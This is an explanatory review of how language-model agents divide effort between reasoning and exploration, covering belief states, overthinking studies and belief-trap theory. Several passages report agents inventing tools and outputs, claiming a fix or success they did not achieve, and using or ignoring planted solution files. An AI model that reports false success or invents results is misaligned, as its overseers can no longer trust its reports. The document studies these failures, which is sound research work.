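# Reasoning and exploration in language-model agents on long tasks

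## Agents that cannot see their whole environment

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, may write out some reasoning, and outputs an action. Software carries out the action and returns a new description. Such agents browse websites, repair computer programs and play text adventures. Their longer tasks, called long-horizon tasks, take dozens to thousands of dependent steps. The agent usually starts without facts it needs to succeed, such as which file contains the bug or which room contains the key. It can reason about these facts or act to discover them. Research on how agents divide their effort between reasoning and acting has relied heavily on text games, because in a game the experimenter knows every fact that the agent lacks.

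### The agent loop

A run begins with an instruction and a first observation, the environment's text description of what the agent can perceive. The harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools, places both in the context, the text the model receives as input. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 122 text games, uses a very simple harness. A short prompt asks for one brief command at a time, and the harness records each observation as a user message and each command as the model's reply. An interaction step is one action and the observation that follows it. The context grows with every step until it exceeds the model's input limit and the harness has to cut or summarise it.

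The short run below is invented. The instruction is to get out of the house.

| Step | Reasoning trace | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | Study. A locked door leads east. On a shelf stand four closed boxes: red, blue, green and white. |
| 1 | The door needs a key. One of the boxes may hold it, so I will start at the left. | open red box | The red box is empty. |
| 2 | Three boxes remain. | open blue box | Inside the blue box lies a brass key. |
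| 3 | This should fit the door. | take brass key | Taken. |
| 4 | | unlock door with brass key | The lock clicks. |
| 5 | | go east | Cellar. It is too dark to make anything out. |

An environment is partially observable if its observations leave out part of its state, which is everything true in the environment at a given time. For example, a key may be in a blue box from the start, though no observation has reported it yet. The agent then has to work from a belief about the state, either a single guess or probabilities over several possibilities. Even after it finds the key, it may not know what is in a dark cellar.

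### States, observations and beliefs in symbols

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write it as a tuple:

(S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, μ₀)

S is the set of possible states. In the invented game, a state records where the key lies, whether the door is locked and where the agent stands. A is the set of actions and O the set of observations. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. R assigns a reward to each action in each state, γ discounts later rewards by a factor between 0 and 1, and μ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent never receives s, however.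 It has only its history h, the sequence of its own actions and observations. Many studies of language-model agents use a variant of this model. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, makes the transitions deterministic and gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the run.

A belief b assigns a probability b(s) to every state, given the history so far. *Belief Memory* (2026) credits this definition to a 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule produces the new belief in two steps. The first predicts what the action did to the state:

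b̂(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The second corrects the prediction by how well each state explains what the agent then observed:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · b̂(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) · b̂(x)

At step 1 of the game, each box starts with probability 1/4. The key doesn't move, so the prediction leaves these probabilities unchanged. The observation "empty" has probability 0 if the key is in the red box and 1 if it is elsewhere. Multiplying each box's probability by the matching value and dividing by the total of 3/4 gives 0 for red and 1/3 for each of the other boxes.

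Prediction matters once the environment changes by itself. If a caretaker moved the key one box to the right every minute (and from white back to red), a minute after finding red empty the agent would have to rule out blue instead. Chattopadhayay and Halder admit that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step by mistake. Without it, the agent's belief is wrong whenever an action or the passage of time changes the state.

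The belief is central to the theory because it is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an optimal agent needs nothing else from its history to choose its next action. Computing the best plan exactly from a belief is still PSPACE-hard for runs of fixed length (no known method does it quickly in general) and undecidable for infinite runs, so even classical software that tracks beliefs explicitly usually approximates the best plan.

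### Where a language model's belief sits

The agent loop does not compute those two formulas. The context stores text, and the network turns that text into probabilities for the next word. *PABU* (2026) points out that neither the environment's dynamics nor the ideal summary of a history is available in practice, so standard agents condition on the whole history. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) notes that these agents treat the history as a sufficient account of the state and do not model how uncertain they remain about it.

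Chattopadhayay and Halder show that no part of the agent has to maintain a consistent belief. The four boxes illustrate why. Suppose one agent opens the red box and then the blue one, another opens blue and then red, and both find nothing. Both should now assign probability one half to green and one half to white. But a language model computes its action from the transcript, and their transcripts differ, so the two agents may act differently. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network recovers a consistent belief anyway.

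Researchers usually test whether a language model represents the state of its environment by using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed two early language models, BART and T5, after training them further on transcripts from TextWorld, a generator of text games. The probe had to classify each proposition, such as whether a chest contains a key, as true, false or unknown. It got every proposition right for 95% to 97% of entities, compared with about 75% when it used a network with random weights. It got the entire state right in only 49% to 54% of cases. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) highlights the "unknown" category because the models distinguished facts that the text had not yet specified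 from facts known to be false. An agent needs that distinction to know that there is something left to look for. The results for whole states are less encouraging, since a plan with many steps can fail if the agent is wrong about one entity.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models of up to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B, long strings of letters from hidden Markov models. These processes move between unseen states and emit a letter at each move, so Bayes' rule gives the correct belief about the current state at every point. An earlier study, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), had found the correct beliefs in the activations of networks trained on such data. Balcells and colleagues found them in general-purpose models that had only read the string.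 A linear probe recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Replacing the belief inside the network with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, which suggests that the model uses it. But the team trained and tested these probes only after the model had read 15,000 letters from a process that never changed, and few agents get so much evidence about one fixed environment before they have to act. The models also had no actions to choose, since their task was to predict letters.

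An agent may also fail to act on a belief represented in its activations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, on a small text grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The model saw the entire grid at every step. In three illustrative cases, it walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately about the same position. These selected cases show that the failure occurs, but not how often, and they are a reason to measure an agent's beliefs and behaviour separately. Researchers can measure beliefs with probes, or they can append yes-or-no questions to the agent's history and compare the answers with the true state, as *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) does for agents in simulated households.

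### What an action can do that a thought cannot

The first language-model agents either reasoned or acted. Chain-of-thought prompting made a model write out its reasoning before answering, without outside information, while other systems mapped observations straight to commands. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two by enlarging the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all texts. An action from L, called a thought or reasoning trace, is added to the context and can shape later choices, but it doesn't change the environment and produces no observation. In the paper's question-answering tasks, a thought came before every action, but in longer games the model chose when to write one. The name ReAct has since come to mean reasoning before every action.

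Yao and colleagues tested ReAct, which prompts a model to write thoughts as well as actions. They used PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the best of six ReAct prompts solved 71% of the games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. The cause of this gain is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, lower that performance.

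Newer models write reasoning traces without such examples because their developers trained them to. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) summarises the process as x → z → y, where the model produces a trace z from a prompt x, then an answer y from both. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to maximise the expected reward R(x, y). This reward depends on the answer and not on the trace, so training favours whatever traces lead to correct answers. Everything needed to solve a mathematics problem is already in x or in what the model learned during training. The model reasons the same way in an agent loop, where it also faces questions whose answers are in neither place.

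If the key is equally likely to be in each of the four boxes, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When the agent opens one box, it finds the key with probability 1/4, and no uncertainty remains. With probability 3/4, the key is in one of the other three boxes, and the uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so opening one box removes 0.81 bits on average. If the key isn't in the first box, opening a second removes 0.92 bits on average. If it isn't there either, opening a third removes the last bit. On average, the agent needs 2.25 openings to know where the key is.

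Thinking removes none of it, however long it goes on. The model writes its trace z from the history h, without access to the state s, so the trace is no likelier in one state than in another that fits the same history. Bayes' rule then gives

P(s | h, z) = P(s | h) · P(z | h, s) / P(z | h) = P(s | h),

because the two probabilities of z are equal and cancel. A trace can of course change what the agent believes. Suppose that after a page of reasoning about how people store keys, the agent puts 97% on the blue box and 1% on each of the others. The entropy of its belief has dropped from 2 bits to about 0.24, yet if the boxes really are equally likely, the key is still somewhere else three times out of four. The agent has become more confident without becoming better informed. Researchers call reliance on internal reasoning where feedback is needed overthinking.

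*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) makes the same distinction for web agents and proposes giving them more interaction steps instead of longer reasoning at each step. Yao and colleagues had already found both benefits and drawbacks when they compared a model that only reasoned with one that could also search. They tested both on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and sorted 50 failures of each by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none when it could also search. However, 47% of the searching agent's failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which it repeated the same thoughts and actions, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. Its overall score was also slightly lower, at 27.4% against 29.4%.

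Bits are also a poor guide to usefulness, since a fact may be uncertain without mattering to any choice. Okcu and colleagues use a standard quantity for this, the expected value of perfect state information:

I = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)]

Here V(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and E averages over the belief. The first term is the value the agent could expect if it learned the state before choosing, and the second is the value it can expect from its best choice now. If the agent may open only one box and the key is worth 1, the terms are 1 and 1/4, so learning the state first would be worth 0.75. Learning the colour of the carpet would be worth nothing, even if the agent were just as uncertain about it.

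### When thinking is enough

The argument from the boxes applies only to facts that the history leaves open. Much of what an agent needs to know follows from what it has already seen, and it should work this out by reasoning. Suppose an agent in a crafting game has read that one log makes four planks, two planks make four sticks, and a pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks. The sticks use two planks and the head takes three more, so a pickaxe requires five planks, and therefore two logs. Exploring further would only waste steps because the recipes already determine the answer, though the agent still has to do the calculation to know it.

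Reasoning can also use knowledge from training to choose where to search. The example assumed equal chances as the prior for Bayes' rule, but a model that has read millions of descriptions of houses has grounds to look for a lamp on a desk before looking in the fridge. Yao and colleagues tested a version of their ALFWorld prompt whose thoughts covered only the state of the environment and what remained to be done. It solved at best 53% of the games, against 71% for the full version, and in many of its runs the model misjudged where an object was likely to be. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), switching thinking on improved most models' answers to factual questions, especially questions that needed several linked facts. Two small Qwen3 models gained nothing from it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, perhaps because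 they had never learned the facts.

Reasoning may also help an agent act on a belief it already has. In their fully visible grid, Okcu and colleagues decoded gpt-oss-20b's belief from its activations, then measured how much less value the model's action had than the best action under that belief. This belief-action gap averaged 0.467 when they forced the model to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded belief became more diffuse after reasoning, so a sharper picture of the state cannot explain the improvement. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction because the team had to infer the values from the model's own moves. For moves made without reasoning, the fitted values predicted only 29% of new cases, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

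### The standard test environments

How much a result shows about exploration depends on what the test hides from the agent. TextWorld games hide the contents of closed containers and of rooms the agent has not entered. Cui and colleagues include ten of these games in TALES, and in each one the player must find and prepare the ingredients of a recipe. The player earns a point for each sub-goal. The easiest game takes 7 moves in a single room and is worth up to 3 points, while the hardest takes 44 moves across 12 locations and is worth up to 11.

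ALFWorld sets household chores, such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp, in a home that can have more than 50 places to look. The agent mainly lacks knowledge of where objects are. It also learns little from failed commands, because the reply is always "Nothing happens", whether the game did not recognise the words or the action was impossible. Some tasks take an expert program more than 50 steps, though the twelve that Cui and colleagues chose average about 6. The only reward is a 1 for completing the chore.

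ScienceWorld turns primary-school science into tasks for an agent in a small simulated world. The agent has to find materials and instruments, and it learns what a procedure does by carrying it out. It can often do the same thing in more than one way, such as heating a substance in an oven or in a blast furnace in the workshop. Reference solutions average 42 steps, and the agent gets partial credit for partial progress. Some mistakes make the task impossible to finish unless the agent restarts the game.

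The hardest text games were written for people. The Jericho collection gathers 54 of these adventures, in the tradition that Infocom, the maker of *Zork*, popularized in the 1980s. Players have to discover the map and the solutions to the puzzles, and in some games the goal as well. The reference solutions take from 17 to more than 500 steps, with an average of 87. Each game awards points for milestones. Cui and colleagues convert the scores to a scale of 0 to 100 and stop every run after 100 steps. A perfect player would have 57% of the points by then, and no agent in their tests came near that score.

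The crafting environments differ more in what they conceal. In TextCraft, the agent has to build an item from simpler ones, and the prompt includes the recipes. The length of a run depends on the number of intermediate items, and *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) describes the reward as coming only at the end. Because the agent can see the recipes, it has little to discover, so TextCraft tests planning more than exploration, and a poor score is weak evidence that an agent explores badly.

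Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. It generates a new map for each run and shows the player only the nearby terrain. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) list 22 achievements as the measure of success. Many depend on earlier ones; making a wooden pickaxe, for example, requires a table. Runs are long, and the expert demonstrations generated for the paper average 7,887 steps.

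In Little Alchemy 2, the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements two at a time. Some pairs yield a new element that can be used in further combinations. The game has no map, but it hides the table of which pairs work, which covers several hundred elements. Experimenters typically allow a fixed number of attempts and count the distinct elements the player discovers, so the entire task is exploration.

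## How reasoning before acting produces false beliefs

An agent that puts 97% on the blue box after a page of reasoning is badly calibrated, but opening the box would correct its belief. The greater danger is that the agent keeps reasoning from the guess without checking it. In the proposed mechanism, the agent lacks a fact, fills the gap with a likely guess, and writes conclusions based on that guess into its context. Some steps later, it reads those conclusions as if the environment had reported them. The evidence comes from separate experiments that each cover part of this sequence, and there is very little evidence for the final part.

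### A guess that turns into a memory

In this invented run the agent again has to get out of the house, and the key is in the blue box.

| Step | Reasoning trace | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | Study. A locked door leads east and an open one north. On a shelf stand four closed boxes: red, blue, green and white. |
| 1 | The door needs a key. People keep keys close to the door, so it will be in the white box at the end of the shelf. I will take that box with me. | take white box | Taken. |
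| 2 | I have the key now. The next room may be dark, so I should find a lamp before I unlock the door. | go north | Hall. A lamp stands on a table. |
| 3 | | take lamp | Taken. |
| 4 | I have the key and the lamp, so I can go back. | go south | Study. A locked door leads east and an open one north. On a shelf stand three closed boxes: red, blue and green. |
| 5 | | unlock door with key | You have no key. |

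At step 1 the agent doesn't know where the key is. It could have opened the white box to check for it, but it guesses instead. At step 2 the guess has become "I have the key", although "Taken" referred only to the box. The agent then goes to the hall, which makes sense given that belief. By step 4 the agent's own sentences are the only text in the context that gives a location for the key, and nothing from the environment contradicts them until step 5. An agent that explains away even that message is in what researchers call a belief trap.

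*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, labels these errors separately. One label covers inventing a state that doesn't exist, as the agent does at step 2. Another covers forgetting, which would apply if the agent had opened the white box, found it empty and later lost track of that. Other labels cover claiming actions that aren't in the record and claiming success against the evidence. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) applies a stricter standard, under which a thought counts as a hallucination if it goes beyond the evidence gathered so far, even when it draws on the model's own knowledge. The guess at step 1 would already count as one. This standard is too strict for studying exploration, because an agent needs guesses to decide where to look first. The error in the example begins when the agent starts treating its guess as fact.

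### Filling the gap

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes it invent what it cannot observe. They wrote requests based on 296 tools, such as a function that returns the current time in a particular village, and removed any request that a model could partly answer from memory. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the correct response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. A judge model counted the responses that made up a tool and its output, or misused the irrelevant tool.

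The team then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks. One version called tools directly, while the other had to write a reasoning trace first. Both versions had the same training data, reward function and settings.

| Model | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
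| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training on school mathematics, which involves no tools, also raised the failure rates. A general decline in the model's abilities is unlikely to explain the increase under tool-use training, because its score on one standard instruction-following benchmark fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8.

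This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, though. The model trained with reasoning also learned the task much better, and some of its inventions may come from a stronger habit of calling tools. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt for reasoning models included an instruction to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged them to call something. The effect is also smaller when the same model runs with its reasoning switched on or off. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the failure rate from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tools (from about 12 responses to 16) and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant one. For Qwen3-32B, the rates rose from 5.1% to 8.8% and from 46.6% to 50.7%. The failure rate rose in all four comparisons, but these are small open models on single-step tasks.

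A more basic limit is that Yin and colleagues measured whether models admit ignorance when they have no way to find the answer. An agent in a text game can usually go and look, and agents often do when they can. In an experiment in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers hid an error message that a coding agent had already received. In all nine cases, the agent ran another command and got the same error again. The sample is small, but the agent could have guessed the message each time and didn't. Yao and colleagues likewise found no invented facts among the sampled failures of their searching agent.

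Thinking can lead an agent to rely on its own conclusions instead of checking them. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes runs that failed with thinking switched on and succeeded with it off. In some, the agent calculated in its reasoning trace and gave a confident wrong answer, whereas without thinking it called a code tool. In others, a strong prior about part of the question led the agent to search for confirmation of it, while a neutral query found the answer in a single call. One agent concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate how thinking can hurt, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

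### Building on the guess and reading it back

A false guess does more harm when later steps depend on it. *AgentLTL* (2026) notes that agents produce plausible identifiers from memory instead of taking them from tool outputs, and that one wrong identifier can corrupt the calls that follow. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a formula for how errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects itself, then t steps are all right with probability pᵗ. The same arithmetic applies to guesses. If five independent guesses are each 90% likely to be true, there is a 59% chance that all five are. A reasoning trace can contain five guesses in one paragraph, before the agent has checked any of them against the environment.

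An agent's earlier reasoning influences what it does next. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, showed this with Kimi-K3, a 2026 model whose full reasoning traces are visible. At a given turn, they sampled 16 next actions with the earlier reasoning in the context and 16 with it deleted. Deleting it significantly changed the choice of action in 25.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix, and in 37.9% on MCP-Atlas, whose tasks involve many unfamiliar tools. In a further experiment, they deleted the model's reasoning at every turn before it chose its action. The share of tasks it solved fell from 89.0% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 65.0% to 56.0% on MCP-Atlas, so on balance the agent benefits from its reasoning.

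An agent's earlier mistakes can also lead it to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived one per turn. They then made a chosen share of the earlier totals in the history wrong. The larger this share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They scored each update relative to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline came from new errors rather than old ones carried forward. Larger models were no less prone to this. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues an error-filled history with more errors.

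However, those models answered without reasoning. Models that reasoned before each answer were largely unaffected by the planted errors, which is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning alone causes false beliefs. Perhaps reasoning leads a model to work out each update afresh instead of imitating the pattern in its context. This protection may not extend far beyond such tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) compares the result with an earlier finding that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

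It is still a conjecture that the agent mistakes its own guesses for observations. Deleting a reasoning trace can show that the agent uses it, but not that the agent confuses it with feedback. A wrong total in a sum also differs from a false claim about a hidden key, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. Harnesses such as the one in TALES label thoughts and observations differently, and a model could use those labels to discount its own guesses unless a summary of the history has removed them. A direct test would insert the same false sentence into the history as a thought in one run and as an observation in another, then compare how much the agent's later actions depend on it.

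There is also some evidence that guesses don't always become beliefs. On SWE-bench Verified, Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi-K3 tended to write out from memory what it took to be the project's original fix, and to abandon this guess later. This happened at nearly the same rate in every harness they tried.

### The reasoning-action dilemma

In *The Danger of Overthinking* (February 2025), Cuadron, Li and colleagues tried to measure how much agents rely on their reasoning when they should be consulting the environment. They describe a "reasoning-action dilemma" that an agent faces at every turn. It can act and get feedback, which takes time and context space, or it can simulate the action's outcome in its reasoning, where the result is only as good as its knowledge. They define overthinking to include failing to use feedback as well as failing to seek it.

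They looked for it in SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to explore a codebase, change it and test the change. All the models ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents. Three patterns emerged when the team read the transcripts:

- Analysis paralysis: the agent keeps extending its plans and hardly carries any of them out.
- Rogue actions: after an error, the agent issues a series of dependent actions in one turn, each of which assumes that the one before it worked.
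- Premature disengagement: the agent ends the task because its reasoning predicts success or failure, without checking.

Rogue actions come closest to the proposed mechanism, because the agent has to supply the missing results itself. Premature disengagement can also leave the agent with a false belief. In one of the paper's examples, an agent says it has fixed an indentation error and finishes the task without applying the fix.

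Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each transcript for these patterns on a scale from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3 meant that the agent kept interacting with the environment, and scores of 8 or more meant that it relied entirely on its own reasoning. The prompt did not use the word "overthinking", and Claude had no information about whether the agent had solved the issue. Four experts scored 20 of the transcripts by hand, and Cuadron and colleagues report that the experts' scores correlated strongly with Claude's. The reasoning of OpenAI's o1 is hidden, so Claude could score that model only on its visible behaviour.

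The paper gives the number of transcripts as 4,018 in one place and 3,908 in another. It counts 19 models but lists 17, perhaps because o1 ran in several settings. Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average and the others 2.2, which is about 1.6 times as high, though the paper describes this as "nearly three times". On the fitted lines, each extra point in score corresponded to a drop in the share of issues solved of 7.9 percentage points for reasoning models (R² = 0.89) and 15.9 for the others (R² = 0.84).

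Cuadron and colleagues also used the overthinking score to choose between attempts. At low reasoning effort, o1 solved 21.0% of issues for $400. When they ran it twice on each issue and kept the attempt with the lower score, it solved 27.3% for $800. With three attempts it solved 30.3%, slightly more than the 29.1% it solved in a single run at high effort, which cost $1,400.

### What the overthinking score measures

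These results do not establish that overthinking makes agents fail. An agent that can't make sense of a codebase may resort to planning because it is failing. Under the judge's instructions, rogue actions follow setbacks, so an agent has more chances to get a high score when a run goes badly. Choosing the attempt with the lower score shows only that the score helps predict success, as any sign that a run went badly would. Cuadron and colleagues didn't compare this method with a simpler rule, such as keeping the attempt in which the agent ran the most tests.

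Model size complicates the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because smaller models scored higher in both groups. The three non-reasoning Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, averaged 5.0, well above the mean of 3.5 for all reasoning models. Three models of the same sizes trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 6.7, and the gap between the two families was narrower at 7 and 14 billion parameters than at 32 billion. Yet two other pairs of large models showed almost no gap. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 2.28 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31, while DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, had similar scores. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that the two DeepSeek scores were similar because DeepSeek-R1's training included little reinforcement learning on software tasks.

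The comparisons within o1 are more informative, since they hold the model fixed:

| o1 setting | Mean overthinking score | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 2.77 | 21.0% |
| High reasoning effort | 2.43 | 29.1% |
| High reasoning effort, native function calling | 1.05 | 47.7% |

Higher reasoning effort went with less overthinking. The paper reports that the overthinking score was 35% higher at low effort than at high effort, but the two means differ by 14%, and individual runs varied far more than that. Even so, the result goes against the idea that an agent neglects its environment because it writes too many reasoning tokens. Reasoning of any length can be about what the last test showed or what the model imagines the next one would show.

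Native function calling had a much larger effect. It lets the model issue an action in a structured format that its developers trained it to use, instead of writing the action as text as the prompt instructs. At the same effort setting, the overthinking score fell by more than half with function calling. Some of what the judge recorded as a preference for reasoning may therefore have been trouble with the action format. Cuadron and colleagues are cautious about the gain in solved issues, because function calling raised o1's score on a separate test of multi-turn tool use only from 36% to 41%.

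The scoring rules are also open to doubt. The judge's instructions give a 10 to an agent that sends several actions in one turn after a setback, and a 0 to an agent that repeats the same failed fix, as long as it waits for the error each time. The second agent is ignoring feedback and may well be acting on a false belief about the cause of the error. The score penalises agents for not waiting for feedback, but not for failing to learn from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, was also one of the models tested, so it scored its own transcripts.

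### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. The closest thing to a test of newer models is a study by Zeng and colleagues, who ran six 2026 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They measured waste, meaning text that a judge model considers removable without loss of useful work, so their figures are not comparable with overthinking scores. An invented fact that the agent later used might not count as waste. But they also sorted Kimi-K3's reasoning by its function, at several levels of effort.

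As Kimi-K3's reasoning effort increased, the share of its reasoning spent deriving conclusions from information it already had fell or stayed nearly level on all five sets of tasks. That share should have grown if longer reasoning replaced observation with inference. The share that grew most was checking results on SWE-bench Verified, looking things up on simulated customer-service tasks, and interpreting tool output on MCP-Atlas and Claw-Eval. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent also took more turns at higher effort, so it was acting more as well as thinking more. But Kimi-K3 wrote 6.6 times as much reasoning at maximum effort as at low effort, so the absolute amount of inference probably grew too. Kimi-K3 was also the only one of the six models whose complete reasoning the team could read, so outsiders can't run the same check on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

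*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) measured the neglect of observations more directly. The study placed a complete solution in the agent's environment, for example in a file named as the solution, and recorded whether the agent came across it and then opened or ran it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used a solution it had come across 17.65% of the time at low reasoning effort, 36.68% at medium and 45.69% at high. More reasoning made this agent more responsive to what it saw, in line with the finding that stronger reasoning models tend to explore better. But effort made no real difference in AppWorld, where agents handle everyday chores such as email through simulated apps. In 97.54% of runs at high effort, the same model saw a description of a command that returns the full solution, but it called the command in only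 0.53%.

An agent that has learned not to cheat might decline to open a file labelled as the answer, and the counts do not distinguish this from failing to recognize that the file matters. The rise with effort is harder to explain this way, since a model with more time to think would presumably be more reluctant to cheat.

More thinking can also leave a false belief uncorrected. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) told GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that did not exist, so the correct response was to change nothing. The model left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest of four effort settings, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. The false belief here came from the user, not from the model's reasoning, and the paper attributes the needless edits to how the task was framed, saying that agents need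 to know that leaving the code alone is acceptable. The decisive evidence is in the code, and Song and Cai (2026) argue in *Ask the World Before Acting* that errors of this kind are hard to correct by reasoning alone.

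## Why false beliefs persist over many steps

An agent that reads "You have no key" has the evidence it needs to drop its false belief, and a long task usually brings more such evidence later. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, offer a mathematical account of why the agent may still fail to recover. They use "belief deviation" to mean the drift of an agent's belief away from the true state of the problem. Their central idea is that the further an agent's belief is from the truth, the worse the agent handles new evidence. Past some point, its mistakes set it back more than the evidence helps, and it stops making progress. Experiments support parts of this account, but the evidence that agents stay stuck is weak.

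### When new evidence stops helping

Zou and colleagues assume that the true state s* stays the same throughout a run. They measure how far a belief b is from it by

Ψ(b) = −log b(s*),

where b(s*) is the probability that the agent gives to the truth. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Ψ is 0 if the agent is certain of the truth, 1.39 if it gives the truth 25%, and 4.61 if it gives it 1%. The measure ignores how the agent spreads the rest of its belief. An agent that considers ten boxes equally likely scores 2.30, and so does one that puts 90% on a wrong box and 10% on the right one. A high Ψ can therefore mean honest ignorance as well as false conviction.

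The theory then compares two updates that start from the same belief, action and observation. One follows Bayes' rule and the other is whatever the model does. The gap c(b) is how much higher Ψ is, on average, after the model's update than after the Bayesian one. The key assumption is that

c(b) ≥ m · Ψ(b) − c₀ whenever Ψ(b) ≥ U₀,

with m greater than 0. In words, once Ψ passes a threshold U₀, the gap grows at least linearly with Ψ. This is plausible if the agent interprets new evidence in the light of what it already believes. An agent convinced that it holds the key might take "You have no key" to mean that it worded the command badly. But Zou and colleagues do not derive the assumption from anything known about language models.

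Suppose an agent has to choose among four boxes and can only ask for hints, some of which are wrong. A perfect update would lower Ψ by 0.5 nats per turn, and the model's gap is 0.4Ψ − 0.2. The agent's expected progress per turn is then

0.5 − (0.4Ψ − 0.2) = 0.7 − 0.4Ψ,

which reaches zero at Ψ = 1.75, where the truth holds about 17% of the belief. Below 1.75 the agent improves, and above it the hints leave it worse off. The table treats the expected change as if it happened exactly on every turn. One agent starts with equal belief in all four boxes. The other has reasoned its way to 70% on a wrong box and 10% on each of the rest.

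| Belief in the truth | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no opinion | 25% | 29% | 35% | 47% | 70% |
| Agent with a wrong opinion | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Both agents update equally well and receive equally good hints. They end up far apart because each agent's distance from 1.75 grows by 40% every turn, on whichever side it started.

### What the trap theorem proves

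Zou and colleagues call a set of beliefs a belief trap region if expected progress there is zero or negative and the agent, once inside, stays inside. Their first theorem says that an agent is in such a region once Ψ reaches a certain threshold. Its proof is much more cautious than the worked case, because it has to allow for an agent that asks different questions from a perfect reasoner. The threshold is at least

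(Ψ₁* + B + c₀) / m,

where Ψ₁* is the perfect reasoner's starting value and B is a constant that depends on how unlikely observations can be. If each question has two possible answers, B is at least 4. With the numbers from the example, the threshold comes to about 14 nats, at which point the agent gives the truth less than one chance in a million. The trap may well begin sooner, but the theorem doesn't show it.

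The proof establishes that Ψ will not fall on average from any belief beyond the threshold, but one clear observation could still bring a particular run back below the threshold, where the proof no longer applies. The proof also requires every possible observation to have some minimum probability in every state. Opening a box violates this requirement because a box that contains the key is never found empty, and exact feedback in a guessing game violates it because it rules out some candidates completely.

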